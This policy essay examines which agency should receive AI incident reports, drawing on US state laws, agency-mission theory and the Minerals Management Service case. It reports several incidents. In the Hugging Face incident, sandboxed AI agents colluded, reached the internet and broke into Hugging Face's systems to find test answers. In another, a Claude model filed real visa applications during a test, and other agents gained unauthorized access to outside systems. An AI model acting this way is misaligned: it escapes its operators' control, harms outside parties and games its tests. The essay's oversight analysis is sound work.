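# Where to house AI incident reporting, and why an agency's mission matters

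## What an AI incident report is and what the office that receives it must do

An AI incident report is a notice to a government office that an AI system has caused or nearly caused serious harm, or has got past the limits its operators set. The sender is usually the company that built the system. California's law requiring these reports for the most capable models took effect in January 2026, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect in January 2027. All three states assigned the reports to agencies created for other work. California and Illinois chose their emergency management agencies, and New York chose the department that supervises banks and insurers. A bill in Congress would assign them to the Commerce Department, while the European Union created a new office. Governments once made similar choices for offshore drilling, nuclear power and civil aviation, and their experience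 provides most of the evidence on whether the choice of agency matters.

The receiving office is the unit that opens the reports, and the host agency is the department that contains it. New York's law separates the two by putting a new AI office inside the Department of Financial Services. California's law names only the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster-response agency.

Researchers use "incident" more broadly than legislators do. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim count any event that "did or could have caused harm to individuals, property, or the environment". They envision reports from users and victims as well as companies.

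### Who must report, and what counts

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, requires every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, to report incidents. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose AI model with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. Those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year are *large* frontier developers. They must also file other documents with the state, including a regular summary (by default every three months) of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

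What they must report is a critical safety incident, which the statute defines as any of four things:

1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that encode what the model learned in training), changes them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and harm results.
3. Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
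4. A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Evaluations designed to elicit this behavior do not count.

"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also be doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes risks from already public information and from lawful federal activity, as well as harm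 to which the model did not materially contribute.

The theft of a model's weights falls under the first category only if someone is hurt, and the same is true of a model's escape from its developer's control under the third. The exclusion for evaluations applies only to the fourth category, so a death during a test would still count under the third. It covers only tests meant to draw out deception of the developer, and a test built to measure something else does not obviously qualify.

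The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* copies the four categories almost word for word. New York's law shares California's definition of catastrophic risk, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes.

### Near misses

A near miss is an event that caused no reportable harm but could have. Three of the four categories exclude near misses because they require an injury or some other harm, and the fourth covers only those that involve deception. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, judged at the end of November 2026 that no AI breakout had clearly met the states' definition. So every publicly known breakout is probably a near miss in the legal sense, including some in which models broke into other companies' computers.

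Federal agencies define incidents more broadly. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices from the federal standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency (CISA). "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for advanced AI. The guidance centers on the control incident, in which an AI agent (a system that takes actions on its own toward a goal) takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the controls its operator imposed. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, points out that such an event counts whether or not it affects anyone outside the company. The guidance also covers control near misses, which stop short of an incident but create a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

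Hoefer's example comes from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. During testing, a model had to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications there in May and August 2026. The department processed none of them. This looks like a control incident under the federal definition, but it fits none of California's categories. Such events may still be worth collecting, because a file of near misses can reveal a safeguard that keeps almost failing, not just the single failure that an accident exposes.

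### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It had reduced the safeguards that normally block hacking, and it ran the models as agents in isolated environments meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents found ways to exchange messages, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. No human directed the break-in, and most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release.

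Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on the test. Roughly 1,200 found one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) also gives the figure of about 1,200, for the week of July 7 to 13. Hugging Face counted 17,600 hacking actions between July 9 and July 13, a number cited in the California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026). The agents obtained a limited amount of private data, but none from OpenAI's customers.

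Hugging Face, the victim, detected and stopped the intrusion and disclosed it on July 16, before anyone had tied it to OpenAI. An OpenAI security alert flagged unusual activity on July 19, and the next day its staff linked that activity to the intrusion. On July 21 OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible. It published a full technical report on August 26, the same day as an independent report from METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study AI risk.

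An OpenAI team had already seen agents posting messages and getting onto the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not recognize the significance of this. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that California's law did not require the company to tell the state. OpenAI did notify the European AI Office, and said it had contacted law enforcement and other authorities.

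### The tasks of a receiving office

If a law required an AI incident report, the office receiving it would have up to seven jobs: take in the report, judge whether the event meets the legal threshold, warn others, investigate, compare the event with earlier ones, publish lessons, and refer possible violations for enforcement.

Intake needs little technical skill. It needs a known address, a secure channel and somebody on duty who reads what arrives. When an OpenAI agent breached a statistics portal of Australia's Medicare system, Fischer and Presta write, the company waited a month to tell the government and then sent an email to a general public inbox. California asks for four items: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Developers may amend a report later. Secrecy begins at this stage, and the statute accordingly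 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law. The legal power behind intake is the duty to report, backed in California by fines of up to $1 million per violation, according to Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*

A report's deadline depends on when the clock starts. California allows 15 days from discovery of the incident, while Illinois allows 72 hours from when the developer has facts that support a reasonable belief that one has occurred. If both clocks had started on July 20, the Illinois deadline would have been July 23 and the California deadline August 4. But if the California clock had started in late May, when an OpenAI team saw agents on the internet, the report would have been due by the middle of June, weeks before any agent entered Hugging Face's systems. The office must therefore determine which date counts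 as the discovery before it can tell whether a report is late.

The developer first judges whether an incident meets the threshold, because it decides whether to file. The office then has to check that judgment. Under the fourth category, it must determine whether a model deceived its developer and whether the deception points to greater catastrophic risk. This requires an engineer who can read the records of the model's actions, working with a lawyer who can read the statute. They would need to finish within a day or two for any warning to be useful. A short, plain description will rarely give them enough information to decide, so the office also needs authority to request more and a secure place to keep it.

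Issuing warnings is the office's most urgent task. From July 16 to July 21, the public knew about a break-in at Hugging Face but not where it came from, and other companies had no particular reason to look for OpenAI's agents in their own systems. OpenAI later found that its models had also entered four accounts on four other services during the incident. The California State Assembly paper recounts that after the disclosure, Anthropic, another developer, reviewed its own cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to outside organizations. A good warning tells possible victims what to look for without showing attackers how to repeat the attack, so the office needs security expertise and legal permission to share confidential material. California lets its office send reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government and state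 agencies once the office has strongly considered the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security.

An investigation is slower and needs the most skill. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* summarizes METR's list of what an investigation should establish, including which models took part, under what conditions, which safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning changed as events unfolded, and whether they tried to deceive people or colluded. METR and Redwood spent six days on their reconstruction, under terms they had agreed with OpenAI. A government investigator without the power to compel records and interviews would also depend on the company's consent. Evidence can disappear early, so that power has to reach back to the first day. Investigators also need enough skill to test the company's explanations.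 For instance, OpenAI concluded that the monitoring system it had in place by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face if it had been running in July. To check that, investigators would have to rerun the monitor on the original records, some from an unreleased model, and account for the hindsight OpenAI gained from the investigation and used to improve its monitoring.

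Comparing incident reports takes years and has no deadline. Hoefer expects an archive of reports to show which failures recur, which safeguards catch them, and which behaviors look alarming in tests but rarely lead to harm. Outside government, METR has already used non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to document 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. To build a similar collection, an office needs a common format, a steady supply of near-miss reports, and staff who stay long enough to remember earlier cases. It may also need other governments' reports. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that states exchange them over an existing platform for financial regulators. The archive would need tight security because it would catalog ways that safeguards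 fail.

To publish lessons from incidents, the office needs staff who can describe a failure usefully while leaving out the dangerous or proprietary details. California's office must produce an annual report with anonymized and aggregated information starting January 1, 2027, and Illinois's must do so starting in 2029. So few companies train models at this scale that removing a company's name may do little to hide its identity.

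Referral for enforcement requires lawyers, evidence that will stand up in court, and an authority able to bring a case, which in California and Illinois is the Attorney General. Illinois penalties run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Referral can interfere with intake. A frank account of what engineers knew, and when, helps people trying to prevent the next incident, but Hoefer warns that it could be just as valuable to a plaintiff or a prosecutor.

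### Who receives reports now, and who would

No US federal law requires AI developers in general to report dangerous model behavior. Merken and Scarcella note that public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of finding it material to investors, but that rule protects shareholders. In October 2026 a White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers to disclose incidents immediately. Hoefer reports that Emil Michael, who oversees research and engineering at the Department of War, is responsible for working out how they should do so.

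A House member introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act on June 25, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). Reports would go to the Commerce Department within seven days, according to InternetUA's *У США хочуть зобов’язати AI-компанії повідомляти про небезпечні збої* (2026). The bill would cover some near misses, such as a model's attempts to evade control or resist shutdown. The FRONTIER Act, which followed on July 23, would set national standards for incident reporting, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes. It would also override parts of state law, a provision that *Congress moves at tech pace* traces to a broader earlier draft. Eleven AI bills cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September, according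 to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). The New York dates below come from *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

| Jurisdiction | Receiving office | Host agency | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | No separate unit named in the law | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours to a suitable authority if death or serious injury is imminent | In force since January 1, 2026 |
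| New York | New AI oversight office | Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois | No separate unit named in the law; the Attorney General also receives reports | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security | 72 hours; 24 hours to a suitable authority if death or serious injury is imminent | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| European Union | AI Office | European Commission | "Without undue delay" | In force |
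| US, federal guidance | AI centers at NIST and the NSA; CISA | Departments of Commerce, War and Homeland Security | None binding | Voluntary, since October 2026 |
| US, White House process | Not yet named | Not yet named | "Immediately" | In design |
| US, AI Incident Reporting Act | No separate unit named | Department of Commerce | 7 days; Commerce then tells Congress within 48 hours in high-risk cases | Bill, introduced June 25, 2026 |

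## What an agency's mission is and why it directs attention

An agency's mission is the work by which its staff, leaders and overseers judge its success. That work may be only part of what the law requires. California's Office of Emergency Services, for example, has had a legal duty to receive AI incident reports since January 2026. That duty becomes part of its mission only if the people who work there and those who set its budget come to see mishandling a report as a failure of the office.

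An agency's mission is easy to confuse with its legal mandate, its jurisdiction and its goals. The mandate is the full list of duties and powers that the law gives the agency. The jurisdiction is the range of places, people and subjects over which it can use those powers. The goals are the results it aims for, such as a number of inspections per year. All four differed at the US Forest Service. *Too Many Things to Do* (Biber 2009), a law review article about agencies with several duties, describes how Congress widened the service's mandate in 1960 and again in 1976, until it covered wildlife, recreation, grazing, soil and scenery as well as timber and water. The service's mission was still timber through much of the 1980s. Its jurisdiction remained the national forests, and its goals included numerical targets for timber.

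The sociologist Philip Selznick gave the word "mission" much of its present meaning. In *Leadership in Administration* (1957), he argued that a leader's job is to define the mission, build values that support it, and develop a "distinctive competence", the thing the organization does unusually well. The political scientist James Q. Wilson, in *Bureaucracy* (1989), started with the agency's work instead of its leader. He held that an agency's culture grows out of its critical tasks, and that the agency has a sense of mission when its staff widely share and endorse that culture. Kettl (2012), in *Bureaucratic Breakdown*, points out that Wilson's front-line operators, managers and executives each work within their own culture, and that breakdowns between those cultures can end in disaster.

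On Selznick's account, a determined director could make a new duty like handling AI incidents central to an emergency office. But Wilson's account implies that the director's speeches will change little until somebody's daily work includes reading the reports.

Outsiders can also keep an agency to its mission. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter studies agencies' reputations, meaning what their audiences believe they are for and can do. Harvey Wiley, who ran the Agriculture Department's chemistry bureau, built a broad coalition behind the Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906, and the coalition later fought off attempts to restrict the bureau's work. Such support gives an agency good reason to keep doing what its backers admire, and an emergency office's backers mostly want it to handle fires and floods well.

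### How staff learn what to notice

Biber draws on Herbert Kaufman's 1960 study of forest rangers to explain how the Forest Service kept its mission for so long. In the 1950s more than 90% of the service's professional staff were foresters, whose profession centered on timber management. Between 10% and 15% of recruits left during their probationary period. The service moved the rest from post to post so they would feel loyal to it rather than to a place, and it filled its senior jobs entirely from within. By the time foresters were senior enough to decide what the service should measure, they had spent decades learning that timber mattered most.

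This affected what the service knew. In the 1970s wildlife biologists began to warn that logging old-growth forests in the Pacific Northwest threatened species such as the spotted owl, but the service was slow to collect data on the owl. Steven Yaffee, who wrote a history of the dispute, found that the service's officials had a "fundamental desire not to know more", because knowledge could only interfere with existing plans. Officials then cited the lack of adequate data as a reason not to act. Some of the service's planning software required a minimum timber harvest regardless of the effect on other resources. In 1991 Congress's audit office found that the Forest Service and the Bureau of Land Management usually failed to do the wildlife monitoring their own plans called for.

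The case does not prove that staffing was the cause. Presidents and the congressional committees that funded the service pressed it to log more, and part of its budget came from timber sales. Biber thinks there were probably more causes than were needed to produce the result. The service did shift in the late 1980s and 1990s, after it had hired people from other professions, but lawsuits under the Endangered Species Act were also pushing it in that direction.

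Officials would bring habits of this kind to an AI incident report. If the report described the Hugging Face break-in, a disaster official would probably ask first whether anyone was hurt or needed help. A bank examiner would ask whether OpenAI had adequate controls and had followed them, and a security analyst would ask how the agents got in. These are all sensible questions, but the fourth category in California's law depends on whether the model deceived its developer, and nobody in those trades has much practice in judging that.

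### Why effort drifts toward what overseers can measure

Biber's theory is about incentives, so it applies even where the staff have no particular attachment to the old work. Extended to incident reports, the argument runs as follows:

1. The host agency has several duties.
2. Some of those duties are easier to measure than others.
3. Overseers reward the results they can measure.
4. Staff and money therefore move toward the measurable duties.
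5. Incident reporting is hard to measure, because its main product is harm that did not happen.

If all five hold, the host will tend to neglect incident reports.

Nearly every host agency has several duties. US federal agencies must all answer freedom-of-information requests and review the environmental effects of their major projects, on top of their own work. An agency's duties also often differ in how easily they can be measured. In Wilson's example, the FBI for years concentrated on bank robberies and kidnappings at the expense of drug distribution and other organized crime. Robberies and kidnappings were easier to investigate and prosecute, and less likely to corrupt agents.

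The claim about rewards is weaker in government than in business, as Biber concedes. Civil service rules limit managers' power to reward or punish employees. Legislators can still cut a budget or hold an unpleasant hearing, and a president can remove an appointee, but doing so uses up the time they hoped to save by delegating the work. The claim that effort follows rewards also needs a condition, since Biber expects the worst neglect where a duty is both hard to measure and interferes with one that is easier to measure.

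The last premise is only partly true. An overseer can count incident reports, check whether the office opened each one the day it arrived, and time how long a warning took to go out, but nobody can count the attacks the warning prevented. Even the number of reports is ambiguous, since it could rise because models are behaving worse or because companies are more willing to report. So a neglected office might appear to be working well because it processes every report on time, even if nobody there compares the reports with earlier ones or questions the companies' accounts.

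Biber stresses that the distortion can appear even when an agency wants exactly what Congress wants and the industry has no hold over the agency. It is enough that Congress is unsure of the agency's aims and therefore relies on measurements.

### A model with two tasks

The economics behind this comes from *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991). A principal (here the legislature) wants an agent (here the host agency) to do several tasks, sees only noisy measures of the results, and ties rewards to those measures. In one example, a schoolteacher whose pay depends on test scores may drill the tested skills and neglect students' curiosity and writing, so a fixed salary could work better than a bonus.

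Noise matters because it turns a reward into a gamble. When the tasks do not affect one another, the best reward rate for a task is

B / (1 + r·c·σ²)

where B is the value to the principal of a little more effort, r is the agent's dislike of risk, c is how steeply the cost of effort rises, and σ² is the noise in the measure. If B, r and c all equal 1, a perfect measure justifies a reward rate of 1, and a measure with a noise of 4 justifies only 0.2. Even a sensible legislature would therefore reward incident work weakly.

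A small example shows what happens when the tasks do affect one another. Let e1 be the host's effort on its main task and e2 its effort on incident work, with rewards of b1 and b2 per unit. Suppose that the host's total cost of effort is

(e1² + e2²)/2 + k·e1·e2

The number k, which must lie between −1 and 1, describes how the tasks interact. If k is positive, work on one makes the other more costly. If it is negative, each makes the other cheaper. The host adds effort to each task until the cost of a little more equals the reward for it:

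e1 + k·e2 = b1

e2 + k·e1 = b2

Solving these for incident work gives

e2 = (b2 − k·b1) / (1 − k²)

After a bad wildfire season, for example, an emergency office's reward for its main task might rise from 0.4 to 1.0 while its reward for incident work stays at 0.6.

| Reward for the main task (b1) | Incident work if the tasks compete (k = 0.5) | If they are unrelated (k = 0) | If they help each other (k = −0.5) |
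|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 1.07 |
| 1.0 | 0.13 | 0.60 | 1.47 |

When the tasks compete, incident work falls by three-quarters even though its own reward has not changed. The host's total effort rises from 0.67 to 1.07, so an overseer would see a busier agency. At a main-task reward of 1.2, incident work stops. When the tasks help each other, the same change raises incident work by more than a third. The numbers are invented, but the direction of the effect depends only on the sign of k. Whether a host's other mission helps or hurts incident reporting therefore depends on whether the tasks compete.

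Mission conflict occurs when doing one duty well makes another harder to fulfill. The standard example is the Minerals Management Service, which leased offshore tracts to oil companies, collected the revenue and policed the companies' safety. Mission displacement occurs when a smaller duty loses staff, money or attention to the main work because they share a budget, even though the two aren't opposed. Critics said this happened to FEMA, the federal disaster agency, after it joined a department built to prevent terrorism. Displacement alone is enough to produce the result in the table, because in much of Holmstrom and Milgrom's analysis the burden on the agent depends only on the total attention the agent gives, so an hour on one task makes an hour on any other more burdensome.

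A cybersecurity agency that traces break-ins every week might have a negative k. Its staff would read a report like the Hugging Face one faster than most, and they would learn about a new sort of intruder from it. k can also be negative for one part of the job and positive for another. An emergency office with a round-the-clock duty desk can take in a report and pass on a warning with little extra work, but the desk doesn't help an engineer who has to work through a model's records.

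An overseer who wants more incident work can reward it more, though noisy measures of that work make this expensive. Rewarding the main task less would also work, but few legislators would reward a fire agency less for fighting fires. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest giving the most measurable tasks to one worker and the least measurable to another. New York's separate AI office inside its financial regulator partly follows that logic, since bank examiners with quotas will not decide whether to read incident reports. The office will still compete for the attention of the department's leaders.

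A mission can also attract staff. Agencies pay less than private firms, and Biber notes that a clear mission is one of their few ways to recruit and keep skilled people. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will do a certain amount of work for a flat wage because they enjoy it. An engineer who could earn far more at an AI company might accept a state salary to investigate AI failures, but would be less likely to join an office that gave that work the lowest priority.

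### Whether to combine duties or separate them

*A Theory of Jurisdictional Assignments in Bureaucracies* (Ting 2002) models a legislature deciding whether to give two tasks to one agency or to two. The legislature sets budgets in advance, cannot see how an agency divides the money, and rewards success afterwards. Ting assumes that combining the tasks doesn't change what either one costs (in the terms above, k is zero), so only priorities matter. If the agency wants to do less on both tasks than the legislature would like, the legislature should combine them, because it can then offer a bonus for succeeding at both. If the agency overvalues either task, the legislature should separate them, because a combined agency would spend the other task's money on the one it overvalues.

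Ting applies this to air support for ground troops. The Air Force prefers to strike targets farther from the front, so Congress has a reason to let the Army and the Marines keep their own aircraft, even though the duplication looks wasteful.

The result suggests that legislators also need to check whether a host agency would spend the AI money on its older work. An emergency office might spend it on floods even if AI incidents fit well with its other work. The case for combining the tasks also depends on a bonus for succeeding at both. Ting finds that without one, separation is always at least as good. A legislature can pay that bonus only if it can see both successes, and with incident reporting it often cannot. A separate budget for incident work therefore looks wise in any host that favors its old mission.

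There is some statistical evidence that combining duties hurts an agency's performance. In *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance*, Carrigan (2018) found that, across a broad set of US federal agencies, those with more programs performed worse. This seems to be mainly because they more often have to both support and restrain the same people or companies. The finding counts most against housing incident reporting in an agency that also promotes the AI industry. It is less relevant to an emergency office, which has no such role.

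Separating missions also has drawbacks. Carrigan warns that splitting conflicting missions can lead to failures of coordination, and that ranking them can lead an agency to neglect the ones at the bottom. Lee (2016), a law professor, similarly objects to the advice that every agency should have one core mission, because an agency that follows it will pay selective attention to problems. *Clarity or collaboration* (2017) presents a formal model in which one agency with competing missions can do better than two when the underlying tasks need coordination. Incident reporting needs coordination because whoever warns possible victims has to know what the investigators have found.

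A legislature can also leave a duty with one agency and have another comment on its work. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which licenses hydropower dams, had long put quick approvals ahead of wildlife. In 1986 Congress required it to take comments from wildlife agencies more seriously. J.R. DeShazo and Jody Freeman, whose study Biber discusses, found that the commission then attached more environmental conditions to its licenses, and that this increase was correlated with greater participation by the wildlife agencies. The correlation doesn't prove that participation caused the change, and an agency can ignore advice. Still, a technical institute could comment on how an emergency office interprets AI incident reports without taking over the job of receiving them.

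### Who picks the host, and why

In *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* (1989), as Ting summarizes it, the political scientist Terry Moe argues that a task's home reflects the preferences of the interest groups and legislators who care about it. He rejected the assumption made so far in this section, that the legislature looks for the home where a duty will be done best. The winning side may choose a friendly department or an independent commission to protect the task from later attacks. Opponents may let a program pass only in return for a structure that will hamper it. Howell and Lewis (2002) point out that presidents also have a large say, because they lead a party and can veto bills.

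Agencies have their own preferences about what work to do. Many refuse new work even when it would bring in money. Wilson explained this partly by their fear of losing their sense of mission. The FBI resisted narcotics investigations, and the Navy and the Air Force have tended to neglect sealift and airlift.

Moe's argument makes it harder to tell why a safety duty fails inside an agency with another mission. The mission may be the cause, or opponents may have assigned the duty to that agency, with little money and no power to compel evidence, because they expected it to fail. In the second case, moving the duty to another agency would not help much unless the politics also changed.

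Sabotage is less likely if the duty had adequate money and powers from the start, and displacement is more likely if the duty shrank whenever the host agency's main work grew. The best evidence for telling these explanations apart would be a duty that recovered after moving to a new agency with the same budget and powers, but governments that move a duty after a disaster usually change its budget and powers too.

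## The Minerals Management Service: leasing, revenue and safety in one agency

The Minerals Management Service (MMS), the US Interior Department's offshore oil agency, remains the standard example of mission conflict. Its leasing staff wanted oil produced and its accountants wanted royalties paid, but an inspector who shut down an unsafe rig delayed both. On April 20, 2010, a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon rig. Eleven workers died, and about 4.9 million barrels of oil escaped. A month later, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered the agency's breakup, blaming its "three distinct and conflicting missions".

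MMS regulated deepwater drilling badly, but it is harder to show that this was because it combined leasing, revenue and safety duties. The scholar who has studied the case most closely thinks Congress and the voters mattered more.

### Why the Interior Department combined the duties

Before 1982 two of the department's bureaus shared the offshore work. The Bureau of Land Management sold the leases, and the US Geological Survey, a scientific body, supervised the drilling and collected the royalties. Christopher Carrigan, a professor of public policy, writes in his dissertation, *Structured to Fail?* (2012), that the bureaus fought over jurisdiction and applications piled up. The Geological Survey's regional offices missed royalties and failed to stop companies from taking oil without reporting it. An independent panel, the Linowes Commission, put the loss at several hundred million dollars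 a year. The Geological Survey's scientific mission had displaced revenue collection.

James Watt, President Reagan's first Interior Secretary, created MMS in January 1982 to collect the revenue, and within about a year he added offshore leasing and supervision to its duties. The House Appropriations Committee approved, because the earlier division of responsibilities had caused "neglect, duplication, and turf wars".

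The new agency handled a tract of seabed from beginning to end. Its staff estimated how much oil and gas the tract held, studied the environmental effects of drilling there, and sold a lease. The company that bought it paid rent until the tract began producing, then a royalty on production. The company also needed the agency's approval for its exploration plan and its drilling permit, and MMS inspectors visited its rigs. About 1,600 people did this work and also collected royalties from federal and Indian land onshore. According to The Washington Post's *How MMS's partnership with industry led to failure*, the agency became one of the government's largest sources of revenue after the Internal Revenue Service. The few powerful people in Washington who took an interest in the agency often wanted more money from it.

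According to Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*, the national commission that investigated the spill concluded that MMS had from its creation "a built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling", which was in tension with its safety duty.

### Misconduct and structural conflict

Much of the public anger at MMS concerned behavior that had little to do with the agency's design. In September 2008 Interior's inspector general reported on the Royalty in Kind program, which took some of the government's royalties as oil and gas and resold them. The investigations implicated 19 employees. Staff had accepted meals, trips and golf outings from the industry, and two admitted to brief sexual relationships with industry contacts. Senior revenue officials had also arranged for two of them to get consulting contracts after they retired.

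A second report, in May 2010, covered the office in Lake Charles, Louisiana, one of five that oversaw drilling in the Gulf. From at least 2000, employees there had accepted lunches, tickets to sporting events, and hunting and fishing trips from offshore companies. The practice stopped in 2007, after a regional director accused a supervisor of taking such trips from a drilling company and then writing a letter supporting its $90 million insurance claim for a sunken rig. One employee told the investigators that almost all the inspectors had worked for oil companies on the same platforms, and that some had known the companies' staff all their lives.

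Misconduct means that individuals broke the rules, usually for their own benefit. A structural conflict would remain even if the agency replaced them all with honest people, because the new staff would have the same conflicting duties. The Royalty in Kind staff sold oil and had no say over drilling safety, so their parties can't explain why the agency had no detailed rules on testing the cement in a well. The Lake Charles inspectors did influence safety, and their friendships may have softened their inspections. But a company can just as easily offer a fishing trip to an inspector from a safety-only agency, who may have grown up in the same town as the company's employees. Moving the leasing staff to another bureau doesn't address that problem, but gift bans and discipline do.

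In May 2010, President Obama treated corruption at the agency and its combination of roles as a single problem. He cited the corruption, and a "scandalously close relationship" with oil companies, as his reason for separating the people who permit drilling from the people who regulate it.

### What the agency failed to require

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill attributed the loss of the rig to a series of missteps and "an overall failure of management". It also found MMS's rules inadequate for deep water, in a passage reposted on a blog as *Here's the section from the National Commission report on the MMS failure* (2011). For example, MMS did not require companies to perform a negative-pressure test, in which a crew lowers the pressure inside a well to see whether oil or gas leaks in, or tell them how to perform one. The crew at BP's well misread the results of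 its test, which contributed heavily to the blowout.

The last defense against a blowout is the blowout preventer, a stack of valves and hydraulic rams on the wellhead meant to seal the well in an emergency. About six years before the disaster, a consultant told MMS that the device might not work in deep water. The agency required no changes, as The Denver Post found in *Tracking down Minerals Management Service's dysfunctional history of drilling oversight* (2010).

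MMS also approved BP's exploration plan and drilling permit for the well without a thorough environmental review, and then approved several changes to the well's design. It accepted a BP spill-response plan that listed walruses among the Gulf's marine mammals and did not discuss how to stop a deepwater blowout. Some current and former agency scientists told reporters anonymously that managers routinely overruled them when their studies pointed to environmental risks.

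MMS's slowest failure was over safety management. In 1991 it began discussing with the industry whether to require every operator to have a formal safety management system. The American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association, wrote recommended practices. MMS left them voluntary, and the government made them mandatory only in 2010, after breaking up the agency.

Some of these failures are better evidence of mission conflict than others. The scientists' accounts fit best, because the managers who overruled them had lease sales to complete, but the accounts are anonymous. The long wait for a safety-management rule also fits, but it could also reflect MMS's habit of developing standards jointly with the industry, which officials encouraged. The mention of walruses in the plan mostly suggests that nobody read it carefully, which could happen in any overstretched office.

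MMS's safety staff were overstretched. The number of Gulf wells producing in more than 1,000 feet of water rose from 65 in 1985 to 602 in 2009. The number of inspectors did not keep pace, and the industry paid better than the agency. Government Executive's *Federal oil rig inspectors hit for lapses preceding BP spill* (2010) reports that when senior Interior officials asked two inspectors what they would do if the government took over the effort to contain the BP spill, both said they would hire a major oil company.

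### Carrigan's rival explanation

Carrigan asks why MMS regulated as it did, without claiming that it regulated well. He addresses the question first in the dissertation, then in a chapter, *Captured by Disaster?* (2014), and in a 2017 book with the same title as the dissertation. His answer depends on separating two possible conflicts within the agency, one between revenue and safety and the other between leasing and safety.

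Carrigan found little sign that revenue collection harmed safety, because the people who did the two jobs hardly worked together. The revenue division was based near Denver and most of the offshore division on the Gulf coast. In September 2008, 69% of the agency's engineers and investigators worked in Louisiana and 5% in Colorado. Among its accounting and budget staff, 56% worked in Colorado and fewer than 1% in Louisiana. The two divisions' computer systems were not fully linked. When a company corrected its production figures, the offshore staff did not pass the correction on to the people who checked royalties. Carrigan concluded that regulation, if anything, hindered revenue collection. The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011) also recounts this finding.

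In the 1990s Congress let MMS keep part of the rent from offshore leases to cover its own costs. Critics had pointed to this rule because it seemed to reward the agency for being lenient with drillers. Carrigan replies that MMS collected this rent only on leases that were not yet producing, so a selfish regulator would have refused drilling permits to keep collecting it. Congress also fixed the amount in advance, so MMS had little to gain either way.

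The same division handled both leasing and safety, and Carrigan accepts that their goals could conflict. Combining them also had advantages, since one environmental study could inform both a lease sale and a safety decision. He argues that a theory of conflicting goals can't explain why the agency neglected safety, because it could just as well have neglected leasing.

His explanation is that nearly everyone outside the agency wanted more oil. In 1995 Congress suspended royalties on new deepwater leases until they had produced a significant amount. Over the next five years the average depth of oil production in the Gulf increased by almost 18 feet a month, compared with less than four feet a month before. Congress gave up revenue to get production, which counts against the idea that royalties drove the agency. A 2006 law required MMS to offer 8.3 million acres for lease within a year, including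 5.8 million that had been off limits. Offshore regulation came up in 21 congressional hearings during the agency's first 13 years, but it came up at any length in only one during the last 15.

Public opinion had moved the same way. In 1991, Americans who told Gallup they would put the environment ahead of economic growth outnumbered those who would put growth first by nearly four to one. By early 2010, more chose growth than the environment, for the first time in the poll's history. Less than three weeks before the explosion, Obama said that "oil rigs today generally don't cause spills".

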